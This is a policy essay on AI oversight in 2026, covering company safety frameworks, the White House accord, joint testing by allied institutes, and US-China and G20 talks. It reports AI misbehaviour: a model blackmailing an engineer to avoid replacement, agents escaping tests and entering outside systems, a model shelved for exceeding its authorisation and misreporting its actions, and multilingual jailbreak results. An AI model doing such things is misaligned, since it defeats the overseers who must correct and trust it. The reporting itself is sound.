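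Another worry is that review delays defensive uses. A model that can break into a hospital's network can also help the hospital find the weakness first. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that governments should work with companies to use AI for defence against the people who misuse it. During a review, defenders lack the new model, while attackers may have a similar one from elsewhere. The American system partly avoids this by giving trusted partners early access, but a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains widely used software would probably still have to wait. This delay is a stronger reason to keep reviews short and early access broad than to have no review at all.

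Andreessen also warned that large AI companies would use regulation to keep out competitors, which economists call regulatory capture. On 30 November, after Amodei called for federal safety legislation, Sacks criticised a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations on similar grounds. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his view that the threshold would burden smaller developers because it is about a hundredth of the computing power he associates with leading models.

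The concern is reasonable because the cost of compliance doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's size. A cost of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $50 million. Secret rules can also favour companies with good connections. Smaller labs were unhappy that Washington kept its testing framework private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

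Lawmakers can reduce the burden on small companies, as California and New York did by applying their strictest requirements only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Large companies can also influence a government that has no AI regulator. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with President Trump, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

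The administration's favourite argument is that the United States could lose its lead over China. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump thinks the race will have a winner and a loser, with no "second place". CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the American frontier, so a review that caused a 30-day delay would use up roughly an eighth of that lead, or less if the developer can keep training its next model during the review. An approval process that took many months would be much more damaging.

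### What existing law can do

Sacks said he agreed with Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that AI companies are liable for their products. Khan had warned that companies releasing unsafe technology could face civil or even criminal cases. Liability can make companies careful without a new agency or an agreed test, and a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of.

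From 9 December 2026, as Constantin notes, the EU will extend strict product liability to standalone software. A person harmed by defective software will not have to prove that its maker was careless, but will still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Only individuals can claim under the new rules, so a company hacked by an AI agent would need another legal basis for its claim. The EU also kept its AI Act, which suggests that its lawmakers did not think liability was enough.

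The largest risks are where liability works worst. A company can't pay more than it owns, so its expected payment is at most

p × min(H, A)

where p is the probability of a disaster, H is the harm it would cause and A is the company's assets. The expected harm to everyone is p × H. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If an AI-assisted pandemic did as much damage, even a company that could sell itself for its full $1.4 trillion would cover less than 9% of the cost. It therefore has too little financial reason to prevent such a disaster, even if courts work perfectly.

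Criminal law has a different gap. The main American law against hacking applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission. It covers a developer who sends an agent to attack someone, but prosecutors would have trouble applying it when an agent escapes from a test and does something nobody at the company intended.

Securities law can make some dangers public, because companies that sell shares must warn investors about major risks. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But such a warning is too general to help a government decide what to do about a particular model.

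### How a company checks itself

Self-policing usually starts with a safety framework of the kind that companies promised at Seoul. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, and had two capability thresholds for each. A model reached "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. The framework required OpenAI to have adequate safeguards before it released a "High" model, and during development as well for a "Critical" one.

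Testers look for signs that a model has reached a threshold, and an internal safety group reviews the evidence and advises the company's leaders, who then decide. When the evidence is unclear, a cautious company can act as though the model has reached the threshold. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, adding stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons.

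The company then publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, safeguards and known faults. These cards can be frank. In the card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that the model had often tried to blackmail an engineer in a fictional test scenario where it was about to be replaced. But companies decide what a card contains, and sometimes when it appears. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025, weeks after people could first use the model.

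Companies can also change their frameworks. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to announce the change and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. The clause is understandable, since one careful company can't remove a danger that another has already released, but it also means the least careful developer could lower the standard for everyone else.

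### The White House accord

Trump invited the companies to the White House on 29 September, after OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that models had gone beyond their test environments. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73% of respondents were concerned that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

Six companies signed the resulting accord: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which has testing agreements with both AISI and the American centre, was not among them. The signatories committed themselves to four layers of checks, whose wording appears in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

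- Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developer intends) during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
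- An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the other three and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to.

The accord usefully covers training as well as release, and its board committee lets worried staff bypass the chief executive. But each company chooses its own auditor, and, as in California, that auditor could pass a company that faithfully follows weak procedures. The accord has no common threshold and doesn't require companies to publish their audits or give them to the government.

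The agreement also has no stated penalty for a company that ignores it (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). Trump called it "morally binding". He suggested that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise" and said he would name an official to oversee it. As of 8 November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

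Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and, according to Basu, considers the job done. Amodei and Sacks both support the text, but their disagreement matters more, because Amodei wants legislation to follow and Sacks wants to avoid an approval system.

### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

Trump's language softened that autumn. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity. On the day of the accord, he promised never to "stifle" the technology. According to the Washington Examiner, five days later he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House has since commissioned a report on AI's risks from the science council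 that Sacks co-chairs.

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). In these statements he accepted that the risks needed managing, but he did not say which guardrails he would accept or who would enforce them. The statements gave companies no new legal duties.

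### GPT-6.1 Astra and the unreleased models

The best evidence for self-policing came the day before the accord, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was due in October for ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and would handle more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it accurately reported its own actions.

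OpenAI gave up a planned launch because of its own tests, though no law required it to. The tests also measured behaviour that the American government's cyber benchmark might not detect. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which later cheated the least of the 20 models in Gray Swan's test. Gray Swan has published no score for the shelved model, so it is unclear how much OpenAI improved it.

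The case is weaker evidence of what companies would do under less pressure. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and OpenAI faced questions from regulators and the press. Outsiders also can't tell how close other models came to failing the same tests. OpenAI's decision concerned release, so it doesn't settle whether the company could keep using the model internally.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on Axios on 24 November, focuses on the internal use of AI models. More than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. They described models far more capable than the public ones, which had been hard to contain or control even in tests. Some staff thought the problem could be solved, while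 others wanted to stop training more powerful models. Another option was to use future models only internally.

The report doesn't establish what share of employees have these doubts, and it contains no test results that outsiders could check. It also doesn't prove that self-policing has failed, since the companies had not released the models in question. Supporters of self-policing could fairly say that the people who knew most had noticed the danger and were arguing about it before the public was exposed.

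But the companies can still use these models themselves, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Under the accord, an outside auditor could examine how a company controls such a model, but the company wouldn't have to tell the government what the auditor found.

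## The case for joint testing by allied governments

Developers release a new model in dozens of countries at once, and most of those countries can't test it. Few governments could hire a hundred specialists, as Britain has, and companies probably wouldn't give unreleased models to every government that asked. Supporters of joint testing think allied governments should divide the work. A few well-equipped institutes would examine each model, and the others would contribute what they could and use the results.

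If ten governments each negotiated with six developers, they would need 60 access agreements, and each developer would have to protect its unreleased model in ten places. With one lead institute per developer, the governments would need six agreements, plus one among themselves about sharing results. Countries without a large institute could still help by drawing on outside experts. When Australia joined a joint test in early 2025, it used experts from five outside organisations, including its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

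### The international network

The closest thing to such an arrangement is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, when it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

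The network's members changed its name in December 2025 after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names that year.

The network holds meetings, writes guidance and runs joint tests, but it has no power over developers or its own members. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what members had agreed on by February 2026, including that an evaluation report should let others repeat the work and should state how uncertain the results are. Members had not agreed on how flexible a common report template should be, or on what evaluators should keep secret.

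In July 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guide, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can score. It doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, tests of agents, uplift studies or tests of how often a model misbehaves, and it gives no advice on interpreting results. It therefore leaves out most of the methods AISI uses for the most serious risks. The members plan to work on agents next.

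### November 2024: one model, three sets of scores

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran its first joint test to see whether different teams would get the same result. The American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on school mathematics problems and on reading questions, some of which had no answer. The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

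| Institute | Mathematics (accuracy) | Reading (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9%, corrected to 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

Singapore's team first scored the model 6.5 points lower in mathematics than the American team did, although both had given it the same eight worked examples. The institutes exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's final answer and in how much text they let the model write while reasoning.

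The reading scores differed because the teams had made different choices. The F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the words in the model's answer that match the correct one, and R is the share of the correct answer's words that the model includes. The Americans told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams gave it basic ones. Suppose all three governments had agreed that a score of 80 would trigger extra safeguards. The same model would have needed them in the United States but not in Britain or Singapore.

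### February 2025: safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore led it with Japan, and AISI led a separate part on cybersecurity. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the prompts on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Japan and Australia ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin.

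On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and in most languages jailbreaks were the most successful attack. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points.

Another AI model graded the answers, and native speakers checked its grades. The speakers disagreed with the AI grader on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Often the tested model had opened with a warning and then given harmful advice, and the AI grader had accepted the answer.

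Some prompts also tested different things in different countries. One involved the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that this copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt did not test whether a model would help someone break the law there.

### July 2025: agents

The largest exercise tested agents. In the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were innocent but easy to handle unsafely. Kenya's institute wrote ten of the fraud tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for the larger agent and 23% for the smaller one.

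These rates don't show how often the agents behaved dangerously, because an agent also failed if it refused an innocent task or couldn't work the tools. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English failed for these reasons. In Farsi, the Canadian team found that agents often started a harmful task but couldn't finish it. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable. Automated judges did worse than in the earlier exercise, disagreeing with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

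AISI led the cybersecurity part and ran the tests with Australia's team and the EU's AI Office. They gave two open-weight models 79 fairly easy hacking puzzles and 40 professional-level ones, with ten attempts at each. In one set of runs, the better model solved 67.5% of the easier puzzles and 10.5% of the professional-level ones.

The teams then changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process and produce, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, barely helped. Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, which makes a model's output more random, cut one model's average score on the easy puzzles by about 39%. The report's summary and detailed results differ on which of the two models was sensitive to temperature.

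Some failures were the testers' fault. In one puzzle, they told the model to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of a fault in the test environment in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. If several governments had relied on those scores, they would all have risked underestimating the models.

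The finding about computing budgets is also out of date, since a higher limit does help newer models. Allies that agree on a common method therefore need a quick way to revise it.

### What governments can share

Methods and software are the easiest to share. AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot are free, and the institutes used both in the 2024 trial to see how well their tools worked together. The United States did not take part in the July 2025 exercise, but the other members still used the American centre's version of the harder hacking puzzles.

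Results are harder to share, because they can embarrass a company or help an attacker. In reports on its 2025 exercises, the network concealed which model got which score, so a government could not use them to make decisions about a particular product. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold material such as jailbreak techniques and the questions used to test knowledge of weapons. In the EU, the AI Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets it obtains from developers.

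A government needs the developer's consent to share access to an unreleased model, and every extra tester increases the risk of a leak. None of the three joint reports describes a test of an unreleased model.

Classified findings are the hardest to share. Intelligence agencies usually share secrets on condition that the recipient doesn't pass them on without permission. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have exchanged intelligence closely for decades, but most members of the testing network are outside that group. AISI could learn of a result from the NSA and be unable to tell its French counterpart. Governments can sometimes pass on a warning without all the evidence. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, for example, the United States warned its allies that an attack was likely but did not show them all the supporting intelligence, and some of them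 were unconvinced.

### How one test could serve several governments

Under mutual recognition, several governments would accept one institute's test instead of each repeating it. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have done this with chemical safety data since 1981. They accept each other's data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and quality rules, but each government still decides whether to allow the chemical.

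In a similar scheme for AI, governments could first agree on which risks to test, how much elicitation to do and what the report must contain. The developer would give the model to one lead institute, and the other governments could contribute tasks, such as tests in their own languages. The lead institute would run the evaluation and send its partners the report and, where security allowed, the logs. Each government would then apply its own law. The European Commission might demand changes, while Britain, which has no such power, could only advise the developer. If the developer substantially changed the model, the lead institute would have to test it again.

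The partners would have to trust several things they could not easily check:

- The lead institute has the skill to bring out the model's full ability.
- The developer has given it enough access, and has given it the same model that it will sell in their countries.
- The institute's own government will not suppress a bad result to protect a national company.
- Nobody will leak the model or the secret parts of the test.

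Aviation shows how this trust can fail. Regulators around the world largely relied on American certification of Boeing's 737 MAX. After the second of two fatal crashes, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. European regulators then did much more of their own checking before letting it fly again.

Mutual recognition also gives up the protection of a second opinion. Suppose that each institute has a 70% chance of noticing a particular danger. If n institutes test the model independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

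1 − (1 − 0.7)ⁿ

If each test has a 70% chance of catching a problem, and three institutes test independently, the chance that at least one catches it is about 97%, compared with 70% if one institute runs the test and the others accept its result. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because institutes that share software and methods tend to share blind spots. But Singapore's low mathematics score in 2024 was noticed only because two other institutes had run the same test. A sensible compromise would be for one institute to do the full evaluation and another to repeat a sample of it.

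European law creates a further difficulty because it lets a company facing a fine see most of the evidence against it. A British report that withheld its test questions might convince the Commission's scientists but still be weak evidence in court, so the Commission would probably use the report as a reason to start its own inquiry.

### The UK–US partnership and the G7's "trusted partners"

Britain and the United States have gone further than the rest of the network. In April 2024 they agreed to develop tests together, exchange staff and run at least one joint test. Their institutes have since tested several models together, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and Kimi K3. But in September 2026 the White House asked for new models to be held back from AISI, which showed that even the closest ally has access only as long as Washington allows it.

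Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, the Trump administration barred all non-Americans from using them, citing an unspecified national security concern, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify".

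The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France the following week. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that the leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to the most advanced American models. According to the Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, member countries could use the models to build stronger cyber defences against rivals such as China. The leaders' joint statement promised closer cooperation on AI's risks and opportunities, but B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) notes that the G7 has no formal powers.

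Such a scheme would help allies protect themselves but would not necessarily let them evaluate the models. A ministry could use Mythos 5 to look for security flaws in its own network without learning what the model would do with its safeguards off. A scheme limited to the G7 would also leave out four members of the testing network: Australia, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore, which has helped lead all three joint tests.

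### A shared reading of the evidence

Governments that can't share tests can still agree on what the published evidence shows. This is the purpose of the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at Bletchley. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 independent experts contribute. A panel nominated by about 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations advises the writers, who decide what to include. They review research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work, but don't recommend policies.

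The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026. The report is especially useful to countries without an institute, whose officials would otherwise depend on claims from developers or on briefings from foreign governments. It also involves countries outside the testing network, including China, which is on its advisory panel.

The International AI Safety Report can't replace testing, because it relies mostly on published work, which takes months to review. The latest edition came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend AISI had measured in models' cyber ability. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, although most of the models the report discusses are American.

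### Dependence, changing governments and missing countries

Critics of joint testing say it can leave most members dependent on a few. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran its models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya moved from marking answers in Kiswahili to writing new tasks, but the reports don't record it running a model in any exercise. They don't record Canada, a wealthy country, running one either, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern.

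The published records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Governments also test jointly in order to divide the work, and a country that writes good fraud tasks contributes something the leaders lack. But a government that has never run the tests will find it hard to spot a mistake in them. Adan and colleagues propose giving every participant direct access to the models and the lead on at least one part of an exercise. That would be fairly easy with open-weight models, which any institute with enough computing power can run. With closed models, the developer and, increasingly, the American government would have to agree.

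Joint testing is also vulnerable to changes of government. The American institute helped lead the 2024 trial under President Biden, gave only some advice on the second exercise, and was absent from the third. As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no later joint exercise published by the network. Defenders can answer that the technical work has continued despite the change of government. The United States is still a member, the network's guide builds on a NIST document, and the Kimi K3 test took place under President Trump. This is a good reply for methods and open models, but a much weaker one for unreleased models, where allies have already lost access at short notice. A binding agreement on access would help more there than another guide.

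The network also leaves out China, India and almost all of the developing world. Kenya is its only African member. The 2025 agent tests included Hindi and Telugu, but Singapore's staff had to contribute the Hindi analysis because India isn't a member. Automated judges were least reliable in Hindi, Telugu and Kiswahili, so the network most needs help from countries that mostly aren't members.

Supporters reply that a small group of allies can start sooner and share more than a forum that includes rivals. Members can publish results for everyone's benefit, and Britain has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. Members can also test Chinese open-weight models without China's help, as the Kimi K3 results show. But they can test a Chinese model only after its developer releases it or gives them access, and they cannot test models that Chinese developers keep for internal use.

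## The case for an agreement that includes rival powers

Allied institutes can't test models that Chinese developers haven't released, and Chinese officials can't test unreleased American ones. Supporters of including rival powers in an agreement consider this the main gap in what governments have built so far, because a pathogen or a self-spreading cyberattack would harm people far from where it began.

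Suppose that developers in each of two countries have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and that the chances are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is then 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Perfect checks in one country would cut this to 10%, and nothing else that country did to its own developers would reduce it further.

The case for including rival powers has become stronger as Chinese models have gained on American ones. CAISI estimated in 2026 that the leading Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind, depending on the model and the skill. A government that slows its own developers shrinks its lead or falls further behind, so each side has a reason to regulate its own companies lightly. If both accepted the same checks, each would lose less ground by being cautious.

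Opponents argue that staying ahead protects the United States better than a promise from China. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, has called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). An agreement would have to let each government check whether the other was complying, and the two governments have so far agreed to much less than that.

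### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks resumed under President Trump at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, reported that the two sides planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state groups from exploiting the strongest models. This was a sensible place to start, since neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have such tools.

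Former American officials also argued that the talks themselves would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and weaknesses, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China would presumably learn similar things about the United States.

In September, China and the United States held what China's commerce ministry called their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

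The published commitment is only a few sentences long, and the American and Chinese versions, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council said "in November 2026". The Americans called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

The two militaries are also to sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). This could matter in a crisis involving AI. A week before the visit, American and Chinese security experts warned that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*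 (2026)). Their proposals included human control over consequential cyberattacks and a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. China's public summary did not list testing before release or human control, so these may have been topics the United States hoped to put on the agenda.

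### What they have left undecided

A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would require an alert, or what either side should do after receiving one. These gaps could make the channel useless in a crisis. An incident described in the same article shows how hard it is to set a threshold. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian service that publishes Medicare statistics, but OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

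If the model had entered a Chinese government service instead, the United States might have seen a minor accident at a private company, and China might have seen an American intrusion. A rival could easily misread such an event, yet no alert would be required under a threshold based on damage. Requiring an alert for any unauthorised entry into a foreign system would cover it but would also produce many more alerts, and the government can't send one until the company has noticed the problem and reported it.

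According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche similarly argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond. Even with a working telephone line, a country may not answer. After the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers.

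It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The governments had not announced a separate date by 17 November. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the talks there as the round. AsiaOne's report of Bessent's remarks after the meeting mentions no separate session, and no one had publicly confirmed one by 6 December.

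Bessent said that at the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human. This is broader than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither side has explained how the new agreement will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not require anyone to test a new model.

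Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact in their title, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

If officials already know one another and have practised an alert, they are more likely to believe one when it comes.

### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The Miami meeting on 14 and 15 December is the annual summit of the G20, which is made up of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Its members include China, India and Russia as well as the main Western powers, so the group could reach governments that the allied testing network leaves out. It decides by consensus and can't compel anyone.

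The United States has used its G20 presidency this year to argue against new institutions to oversee AI. On 1 September, as technology ministers gathered in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would ask members not to create any. Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that Canada planned to argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

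The ministers agreed a text the next day. IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026) quotes the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as saying that all 20 countries had accepted it. Under the text's "Carolina principles", governments should fund research, help turn discoveries into products and encourage people to adopt new technology. They should use existing rules for each sector where they can, and write new ones only for "novel considerations". A model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself might be such a consideration, but the principles, as IANS reports them, don't mention testing such models.

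Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and wants a more ambitious agreement, which Andy Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office lists its four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
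- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. These standards will matter more than the guardrails, which do not specify who the experts are, what they may see or what happens if a developer fails. The 2023 Bletchley texts left much the same questions unanswered. The main advance would be China's signature, because China did not join the Bletchley statement on testing.

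Burnham hopes to secure the compact during Britain's presidency but has acknowledged that the world can't wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI had just warned him in a letter that AI's abilities could outpace oversight. At the pace AISI measured in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would increase about fivefold in the eleven months before the summit.

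The largest obstacle is getting the United States to agree. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). An agreement that relied on existing national institutes would at least meet the US request for no new bodies, and would also leave each government to judge its own companies.

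### China's testers and rules

China has no single counterpart to AISI. In February 2025 several universities, state research bodies and laboratories formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents them abroad. Its member organisations do the testing. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, runs safety benchmarks. It also helps to run an industry alliance through which 17 companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

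Another member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, does similar work to AISI. In July 2025 it published tests of Chinese and American models for risks including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. For each risk it set a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable danger. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. It tested the American models without any agreement between the two governments, and CAISI likewise tests Chinese models without one.

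China's compulsory checks on AI mostly concern risks other than the most serious ones. Since August 2023, companies whose generative AI services could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, including banned political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. Companies must write at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

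A model could pass all these checks and still be highly capable of hacking. China's broader AI safety framework has covered loss of control and help with weapons since its first version in September 2024, but it is only guidance. The registration system does show that Beijing can make companies submit to checks before launching a service, which neither Washington nor London currently does. China could probably add tests for dangerous abilities quickly if it decided to, but foreign governments would still have no way to confirm the results.

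### China's world organisation and the UN

China wants AI governance to include every country. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. The proposal emphasized helping poorer countries use AI more than checking the most capable models. In November 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson responded to an American supply-chain agreement with nine countries by saying that AI should not be a matter of ideological lines or closed, exclusive circles (曾, 2026, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*). The United States prefers to deal with China directly. Each government has chosen the setting where it has more influence, and neither setting yet includes a way to check models.

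In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 independent experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue's first meeting is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel reviews existing research and reports to the dialogue each year, but does not recommend particular policies. Both deal only with non-military AI.

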